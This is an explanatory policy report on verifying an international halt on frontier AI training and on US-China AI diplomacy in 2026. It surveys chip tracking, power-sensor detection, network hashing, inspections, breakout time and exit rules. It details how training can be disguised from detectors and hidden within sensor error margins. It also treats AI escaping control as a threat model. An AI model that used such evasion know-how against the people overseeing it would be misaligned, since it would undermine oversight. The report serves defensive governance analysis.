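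Some critics would prefer to halt later, when the danger is clearer and AI has delivered more benefits. Supporters of the proposal reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that a halt must come before AI can automate AI research. Once it can, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is already becoming outdated, because AI now does some of the research at the companies that build it.

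Others think a slowdown would be enough. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, wants companies in several countries to continue towards superintelligence slowly, over perhaps a decade. This would let researchers study more capable models and use them for safety work. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be long enough. They also think the first AI systems able to help with the hardest safety problems might be too dangerous to trust. This disagreement is hard to settle without building such systems.

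Another objection is that the treaty is too lenient. As long as the chips exist, a country that abandoned the agreement could start training almost at once, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues keep the chips because people benefit from running today's AI on them. Keeping them makes the agreement easier to accept but makes good monitoring essential.

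### How governments might get there

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign. They sketch a gradual route, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The two governments promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home.
2. They set up secure communication channels, share confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs.
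3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on AI safety, while governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Countries build superintelligence, with safeguards in place.

The first two stages would be worthwhile even if the later ones never happened. A government could want a hotline or a promise about power grids without believing there is a risk of extinction, and the United States and China already reached an understanding in 2024 about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The third stage is a much bigger step, because each country would begin to accept limits on its own industry. MIRI suggests that a frightening accident, public pressure or better understanding among leaders could make that step possible quite suddenly.

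The gradual route also takes time, during which the limits become less strict. MIRI chose low thresholds partly because it expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, negotiators who began two years after the draft would have to cut the maximum from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP to keep it equally strict. Sixteen unmonitored chips can perform that much computation in two weeks.

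## How compliance with a halt could be checked

Since the draft treaty lets countries keep their AI chips, each government would need to know where the others' chips are and how those chips are being used. It would also need to know whether researchers elsewhere were still developing forbidden methods, work that can require very few chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, deal mainly with the chips. Their RAND study draws on published research and interviews with 18 experts, and it divides the problem into four questions:

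- Is a data centre doing the work its owner declared?
- Does that work obey the rules?
- Are the same chips also doing undeclared work?
- Are there data centres that nobody has declared?

A careful cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheater would hide a data centre. That 30 percent chance is slightly below the 32 percent needed to deter cheating in Gan's example.

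The methods in the RAND study are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaty would regulate any cluster larger than 16 H100s, so a method that works well for those projects may be much too imprecise for the treaty.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

**Security features inside the chips.** Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, which could then keep a signed record of every job. Confidential Computing could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received permission, which would make a hidden data centre useless. These features give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that the other country may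 have designed or altered. Chip security has a poor record so far. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip. If the security of today's AI chips proved too weak, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

**Network taps** that both governments had examined would copy a random sample of the data AI chips exchange, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres, but tapping every connection would mean redesigning some of the hardware around the chips.

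Physical sensors measure signs of activity such as power use and heat. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared work on computers they trusted to confirm the claimed results. They would then check whether the declared work explained all the power the chips had used.

**Whistleblower programmes** would give employees a safe way to report violations, and perhaps a reward.

**Interviews** might expose a violation through inconsistent answers, even if nobody intended to reveal it.

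**National intelligence** is the only layer of verification that needs no cooperation from the country under suspicion, but that may also make its results hard for other governments to confirm.

The last three layers depend on how many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. With ten people, it would be about 10 percent. Secrecy within a project lowers the chance of a report further, as in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

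The technical layers answer the four questions in different ways:

| Question | Features inside chips | Devices outside chips |
|---|---|---|
| Is the declaration true? | Signed records of each job | Network taps, or repeating samples of the work |
| Does the work obey the rules? | Tests on the owner's chips | Tests on separate, trusted chips |
| Is there undeclared work? | Complete records of all jobs | Network taps and power sensors |
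| Are there hidden data centres? | Chips that need regular permission to run | Tracking chips from the factory, or sealed servers that need permission to run |

Each layer also makes the others harder to evade. A government that wanted to alter its chips would need engineers, any of whom might reveal the tampering. Three layers that each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation would together have an 87.5 percent chance if their failures were independent. Independence is doubtful for the layers that rely on people, because the same government could intimidate whistleblowers and coach interviewees.

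### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, mainly because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites. Inspectors would count the chips in known data centres, install cameras to check that they stay there, and monitor the factories that make new ones.

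Future chips might prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replied within 10 milliseconds could be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This would spare countries some inspections, but it requires much better chip security.

Chips sold before an agreement are the hardest to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

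Satellites can usually find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. One automated system identified every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A hundred H100s, however, fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air conditioning.

Running at half capacity, 10,000 H100s would need about 56 hours to complete the largest training run the draft treaty allows, and 1,000 would need just over three weeks. Satellites therefore can't enforce the treaty's limits, though they would make it much harder to hide a project as large as those at today's leading companies. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would mainly have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began.

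### Telling training from other work

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether an outsider could recognize training from a chip's physical activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and power use, without access to code, weights or data. The method was about 98 percent accurate overall, but it caught only 43 percent of training that used the most effective disguise. The readings also come through software that the chip's owner controls, so inspectors could not fully trust them.

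An outside sensor avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power supply of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out because the chip periodically stops to update the model's weights, which changes its power use.

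Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training in four ways. The detector caught at least 99 percent of it in three cases and between 48 and 88 percent in the fourth. An extra test for the weight updates raised detection in the fourth case to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer who escaped detection would still lose time.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a record of permitted work on one H200 and flags anything else as suspicious. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, with a typical delay of three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

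That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore an alarm unless many chips raised it together, but nobody has shown how well this would work. The method also needs complete and honest recordings of permitted work. When the recordings were flawed, Kimpson's monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no warning.

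A single meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for detecting training from such a meter's readings, but all the readings it uses come from a mathematical model.

### One data centre under inspection

Suppose a company has a data centre with 20,000 H100s and declares that it uses them only to run an approved model that answers questions from the public. It gives inspectors the building plans and the serial number of every chip. The inspectors compare the building with the plans, install cameras and sensors, and check 300 chips at random. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, the inspectors would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing.

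Routine checks then compare the company's records with what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed for this, which would calculate a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, for all data entering or leaving the data centre. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the company would keep the data.

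Later, the inspectors could pick hashes at random and have a secure computing centre check the matching data. The company could not change its records without changing the hashes. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but the work could still take place inside.

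Power sensors would help to detect that work, but their margin of error matters a great deal. Suppose they can account for the chips' activity to within 5 percent. At half capacity, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so over a 30-day month (720 hours) the unexplained 5 percent could amount to:

**20,000 × 720 × 0.05 × 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

That is more than the draft treaty allows for an entire training run. A 5 percent error would be tolerable under a treaty that covered only the largest projects, but under this one it could hide enough computation to train a forbidden model every month.

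Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to reduce this risk. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry written answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when training a model together. A group of 128 H100s working alone would take about six months to reach the treaty's limit, giving inspectors far more time to notice.

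If the sensors show more power use than the declared work needs, and an employee reports an unexplained job, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first request clarification. A narrow investigation or a temporary shutdown of the chips could follow if necessary. The inspectors might also make a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to settle a specific suspicion. Company staff would accompany them while they counted chips, checked the cameras for tampering, looked for rooms missing from the plans and interviewed technicians.

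Inspectors might find secret training, or only a faulty meter or an inefficient program. If the company refused to let them in, other governments could presume a violation. But governments may be reluctant to demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections that a country can't refuse, though no member has ever requested one, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

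### Research that needs few chips

Monitoring data centres would not stop people from inventing better algorithms. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than eight H100s, which is half the size of the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers also need bigger tests, and most of the chips for those would be under inspection. Inspectors could search the code for large training runs for methods that did not exist before the halt.

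Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, although a few would prevent violations rather than detect them. To uncover secret projects, inspectors would interview researchers with the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. An official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but the official's presence could also discourage honest answers. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, or asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also considers lie detectors, which American intelligence agencies use on their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable.

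Known AI companies would face closer monitoring. They would register research plans before starting and submit results before publishing them. AI systems would search the companies' code for forbidden work, and software would record what employees did on their computers. Inspectors might also work at a company full time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. In the strictest version, researchers would work in secure rooms without phones or other personal devices.

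These measures would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Scher warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Automated checks that reported only suspected violations would protect privacy better than officials reading everything, but somebody would still have to decide what counted as suspicious.

These measures would work best on companies that already meant to obey the law. A secret state programme would not register its plans, so its rivals would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers to find it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it by 90 to 99 percent. Even if that is right, the remaining effort might include the most determined and best-funded projects.

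As long as AI research needs human experts, a secret project has to recruit people who might expose it. Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, such a project may need only chips and a capable model. Limits on research will therefore be harder to verify the longer governments wait.

### Inspection and secrecy

In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a system's algorithms, data and plans for its use. But the same technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so inspectors would learn far too much. Nuclear inspections are less risky because a visit to a power plant reveals little about a country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an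 AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans only military AI, but a weaker one against a halt on all large training runs. To check such a halt, inspectors would need to know how many chips there were and whether they were training anything, but not what a new model was for. Baker and colleagues also think hashes, secure computing centres and Confidential Computing could let inspectors check a company's work without seeing most of its secrets.

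Some secrets would still be at risk. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar danger when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A monitoring device might contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage, so each side would have to examine the design and take apart a random sample of the devices. Vaynman and Volpe's objection still applies in full to limits on research, because a person or an AI system has to read the code.

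Vaynman and Volpe prefer an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI. For example, armed forces might use separate hardware or add technical markers to their systems. Member companies could gain access to government contracts and markets that exclude non-members. The cartel might make military AI easier to limit later, but it would not halt AI development.

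### What is ready now

| Method | State in 2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
| On-site inspections and cameras | Usable now | Governments must allow access, and inspections take many staff |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Technically possible now | It does not find chips already sold |
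| Power sensors | Tested on single chips | False alarms and disguises in large data centres |
| Hash-recording network devices | Designed but not built | Engineers must build and attack a prototype |
| Security features inside chips | Basic versions on sale | Governments could probably defeat them |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods in their survey need years of development. Engineers could probably design and test one of the quicker options, a tamper-resistant processor attached to existing chips, in under two years.

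Governments could make up for missing technology by granting inspectors more access, such as letting them stay in the data centre if no trustworthy sensor existed. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to be more intrusive than one signed after several years of engineering, and secrecy would be a bigger obstacle to it. Spending on verification technology has been small. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, about the price of 140 H100 chips.

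*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests starting with American export controls. Officials could inspect foreign data centres by video and audit how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. These checks would help enforce existing rules while testing methods for a later treaty. But export controls would be an easier test than a treaty between great powers, because a company that wants to keep buying American chips has good reason to cooperate.

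## Power and stability during a halt, and how it would end

If inspections worked well enough for the United States and China to stop training more capable models, the two countries would compete to make better use of the models they already had.

### The lead a halt would freeze

Most recent estimates put the American lead over China at about half a year. Epoch AI found that the lead has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In July 2026 Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, put China six to eight months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released its Kimi K3 model, which a joint American and British government assessment placed about six months behind in cyber capabilities. A reply in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) found a similar gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released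 on 23 October, six months after an American model first beat its score on Epoch AI's index.

The gap looks smaller on test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the two countries' top models only 2.7 percent apart.

Whether a halt would preserve this lead depends on its rules. The gap would remain if both countries stopped on the same day, but if both could train up to an agreed ceiling, China would catch up with any American model at that ceiling. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to a same-day stop, because its limits would prevent either country from training a new model like today's best.

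A halt would also make the leading models more tempting to steal. Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy American models or their secrets. In a race, a stolen model is out of date within months, but during a halt it might remain the best in the world for years.

The American advantage in chips is larger and harder to steal. Parrack puts it at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 percent of the compute capacity it counts and China 12 percent, or about six to one. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run several times as many copies. A halt would also free the chips that companies now use for research, and American companies have far more of those chips.

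### Competition over how AI is used

China has prepared for this kind of competition. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on spreading cheaper ones through its economy. China has more engineers, a growing advantage in energy and a strong position in physical systems such as robots. The bank thinks China is advancing in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

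A halt would make the Chinese bet look better, since American companies could no longer respond to a cheap model with a much more capable one. But the United States would have more chips to run AI on, and robots still fail at most real-world tasks. Caixin's summary of the Stanford index puts their success rate at about 12 percent. If that rate improved only slowly without new models, China's strength in robotics would be worth less than it seems.

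Military competition would continue too. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report (Remler, 2026), describes the Chinese army's plans for "intelligentized warfare", in which AI speeds up decisions and could shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan. Through its military-civil fusion policy, Beijing tries to give the armed forces access to commercial AI, although practical problems slow this down. Remler argues that Washington should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, regardless of how far it is from the American frontier. By that standard, a halt would leave today's military dangers in place, and both armies would keep finding new uses for the models they had.

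The United States would probably benefit more in the first years. After that, the balance would depend on how fast each country adopted AI and on whether China could get more chips. Beijing would surely ask for an end to American export controls as part of any deal. If Washington agreed, it would give up its most durable advantage.

### If only one country stops

China could keep up in AI by using American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. The second category includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If American companies stopped developing AI, China would have less and less to copy.

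Gan turns this into a formula. The follower advances at a steady speed through its own research, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Let *s* be the share of its progress that comes from copying when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, and ln is the natural logarithm:

**catch-up time = lead × [−ln(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*]**

| Share of progress from copying | Time to erase a six-month lead |
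|---|---|
| Almost none | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

Nobody has measured the share of about 80 percent in Gan's main example. Gan calculates it from an assumed catch-up time of about a year, so the example isn't evidence that the United States would have that long. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months would fit a China that relies mostly on its own research.

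A unilateral slowdown is safer than a unilateral halt. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore use some of its chips for safety work and still keep pace. This advantage would shrink if Beijing pooled China's chips in one project while American companies kept competing with each other.

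In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both sides race. A one-year pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29 percent, almost as much as a joint pause of the same length, which cuts it to 27 percent. A joint pause is more useful because it can last longer. A leader that pauses alone is about to lose its lead after 12 months, while a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 percent.

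These results assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country safely reaches the model's most advanced level of AI. If the other country's project continues and poses its own risks, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent. A halt followed by another race might therefore achieve very little.

### Breakout time

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines breakout time as how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI, probably in violation of an agreement. The training run is the easiest part to estimate. Using the standard formula, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent use would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in:

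**10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days**

This assumes 16-bit arithmetic. With the faster 8-bit kind, the run would take about two weeks.

Such a run would match only Grok-3 in scale. A country that wanted a dangerous lead would probably need a bigger one, such as 10²⁸ FLOP on a million H100-equivalents. That would take 289 days with the methods known when the halt began, but researchers might keep finding better ones. The table shows how long it would take to train an equally capable model later if better algorithms cut the required computing threefold or tenfold each year.

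| Length of the halt so far | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 289 days |
| 1 year | 96 days | 29 days |
| 2 years | 32 days | 3 days |
| 3 years | 11 days | 7 hours |

The actual times would be longer because engineers would have to prepare data, repair failures and test ideas never tried at full scale. A ban on research should also slow the development of new ideas. But a country that kept adding chips would shorten the run. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms kept improving, even ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

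Governments could lengthen breakout time by dismantling chips. With a tenth of the chips, the 29-day run would take almost ten months. Taking data centres apart but storing the chips would help less, because the data centres could be rebuilt. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, according to Epoch AI data cited in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

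Countries could also pool the chips or share control of them. Finke mentions proposals under which each country would hold a key to the other's AI infrastructure and could shut it down by withholding the key. Another option is to put new data centres in third countries, where a rival could disable them with less risk of war. A government could seize a jointly run data centre on its own territory, but everyone would know it had done so.

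Secret chips would be a greater risk during a full halt than during a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the slowdown plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones. In a full halt, however, the open projects would stop, so a covert one could catch up using the remaining 1 percent. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, that is 200,000, enough for a 10²⁶-FLOP training run in about two weeks. But those chips have many owners, so one government would find it hard to gather them unnoticed.

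A short breakout time is less alarming if both countries have it, because if one cheats, the other can restart too. The cheater's head start is then roughly the time its rival takes to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 40, because its research is much faster. Cheating would then benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead, perhaps to attack or threaten an attack.

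### Would a halt calm the rivalry?

A halt could remove the strongest motive for a preventive attack. The Chinese leaders in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" fear a permanent loss of power, and an attack looks less attractive if they expect the American lead to stay the same. Both countries would also have more time to make AI safe. Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger of later models by almost two-thirds. If both countries verifiably do this work, the period in which their agreement can last grows from about 19 months to more than 25, because each has more to lose by breaking it.

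Neither government could be sure that the other had no secret project. Each would probably hedge by keeping its research teams together, buying more chips to run existing models and protecting its data centres. All of this might be legal, but much of it would shorten breakout time, and a rival could easily mistake it for preparation to cheat.

Suspicion would become more dangerous as breakout time fell. If a suspected training run takes a month, there is time to get the explanation that the draft treaty requires within five days, and then to carry out an inspection. If it takes three days, the run could be over before the explanation is due. A government might then attack on weak evidence because it thought waiting was too risky.

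A country would usually do better to restart its own training, since that kills nobody and the country can stop again if the alarm was false. Restarting is less reassuring to a government that believes it is already too late to catch up. A halt would therefore probably calm relations at first, then make them more tense unless limits on chips and research kept breakout slow.

### Sarah Kreps's case for moving faster

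In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long "pre-AGI zone", in which states can't tell what their rivals have built or intend to do with it. A government that can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones assumes the worst and arms itself, which frightens the other side. AI makes this worse because much of its progress is hidden in private code and data. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period if governments could observe one another's progress.

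Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars. It might forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and governments that used similar simulations might come to expect similar consequences. A halt would delay these benefits and could prolong the uncertainty for years.

Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can see signs of progress, such as test results and the size of training runs. Competition gives countries reasons to hide these things, and she accepts that a state may suffer if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. An inspected halt could provide the openness without the race. Her objection is much stronger against the poorly monitored treaty in "The Corked Bottle" than against an inspected halt.

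She supports her case with the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. But these all happened after the United States had built nuclear weapons, and by the Cuban crisis both sides had hydrogen bombs, so the arrival of the technology had not ended the uncertainty. A country that announced AGI would likewise leave its rivals guessing what the AGI could do and how the country would use it. Clear information can also make an attack more likely, as the commitment problem shows.

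The case for moving faster also depends on when AGI would arrive. Kreps expects it in 15 to 30 years, so moving faster might remove many years of uncertainty. In the next chapter of the collection, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. If he is nearly right, moving faster would remove little uncertainty and would mostly reduce the time for safety. Brundage notes that outside testers were getting days or weeks with new models in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

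### Deciding when to lift the limits

Countries may agree to a halt without agreeing on its purpose. Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in July 2026, lists dangers that governments might want to reduce: AI that escapes control, military AI that undermines deterrence, engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. A government worried about pandemics might be ready to lift the limits long before one worried about extinction.

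Finke studies a cap on training compute that NATO members and China have signed. Governments could raise the cap in steps or end the agreement altogether. The paper grades seven possible rules for doing so on whether they track the real danger, are easy to check, respect national sovereignty and have worked before:

| Rule for relaxing or ending the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
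|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit rule | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Decide the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

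Progress on safety is the best reason to lift a halt, but governments would struggle to define that progress. They could ask a council of experts, though a country might reject the council's judgement. They could also set technical tests, such as whether skilled attackers can make a powerful model produce harmful output. A model might pass and still be dangerous in some other way. A rule based on AI incidents would be easier to apply, but a country that wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents on purpose.

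Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties then disagreed about those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which countries promised to study the problem before they agreed on binding cuts. Because AI moves faster, Finke would impose limits from the start and postpone only the rules for lifting them.

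Finke acknowledges that if the limits have a fixed end date, companies will prepare to resume at full speed when they expire. If global computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 120 times as large after five years. Ending the halt all at once could then release a huge burst of training, so raising the cap gradually is much safer. Five years is also far longer than the 19 months that an agreement lasts in Gan's main example, where chip numbers keep growing.

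### Leaving early

None of the eight earlier agreements Finke surveys lists conditions that would show its purpose had been achieved. Their exit rules mostly cover a country that wants to leave before then.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, after six months' notice. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia, the only other party by then, could not prevent the withdrawal and abandoned START II, a separate nuclear arms agreement, the next day. A government might leave an AI halt for a similar reason if a third country were catching up.

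North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It withdrew again in 2003, blaming American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many treaty members still do not recognize the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite the legal dispute.

Finke would let countries leave an AI agreement with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which an outsider with enough chips could build a frontier data centre. That would give the signatories time to respond to a new competitor. The notice period would offer less protection if the United States or China left, because both already have large data centres and could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month or less. For the notice to be useful, inspectors would have to stay in those data centres until it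 expired.

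## The US–China dialogue of 2026 and the proposals to slow AI

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other about serious accidents, but they had not agreed to any limits. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Over the same months, AI company employees, a leading chief executive and members of Congress proposed plans to slow AI.

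### From Beijing to Washington

After the Beijing meeting in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). The official Chinese announcement did not explain what the dialogue would cover, and the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) describes two different views of its purpose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. Bessent's aim would require better security but not slower development, while Xie's could include both.

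On 20 September, during trade talks in New York, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Officials from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, under the previous American president. Holding the AI talks alongside trade negotiations gives them a regular schedule, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt them.

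Trump publicly rejected restrictions on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi then stood beside him and called for AI development that was "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi's remarks as showing some openness to setting boundaries.

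The two leaders, however, differed more in tone than in what they offered to give up. Xi's phrase commits China to very little, because a government can promise human control and still train larger models as fast as it can. Xi also wanted the US to loosen its chip controls, which would speed up Chinese AI.

### Two versions of the agreement

The White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

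| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including today's chatbots. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text never uses it. The difference is harmless while the countries are only talking, but if a treaty banned superintelligence, the parties might disagree about whether the ban covered every AI model or only systems far beyond human ability.

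Neither passage mentions limits on training, inspections or chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps argues for faster AGI development in the Perry World House collection. She told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. She thinks this makes bold joint action very difficult.

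### The exchange due in November

On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the Dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news service.

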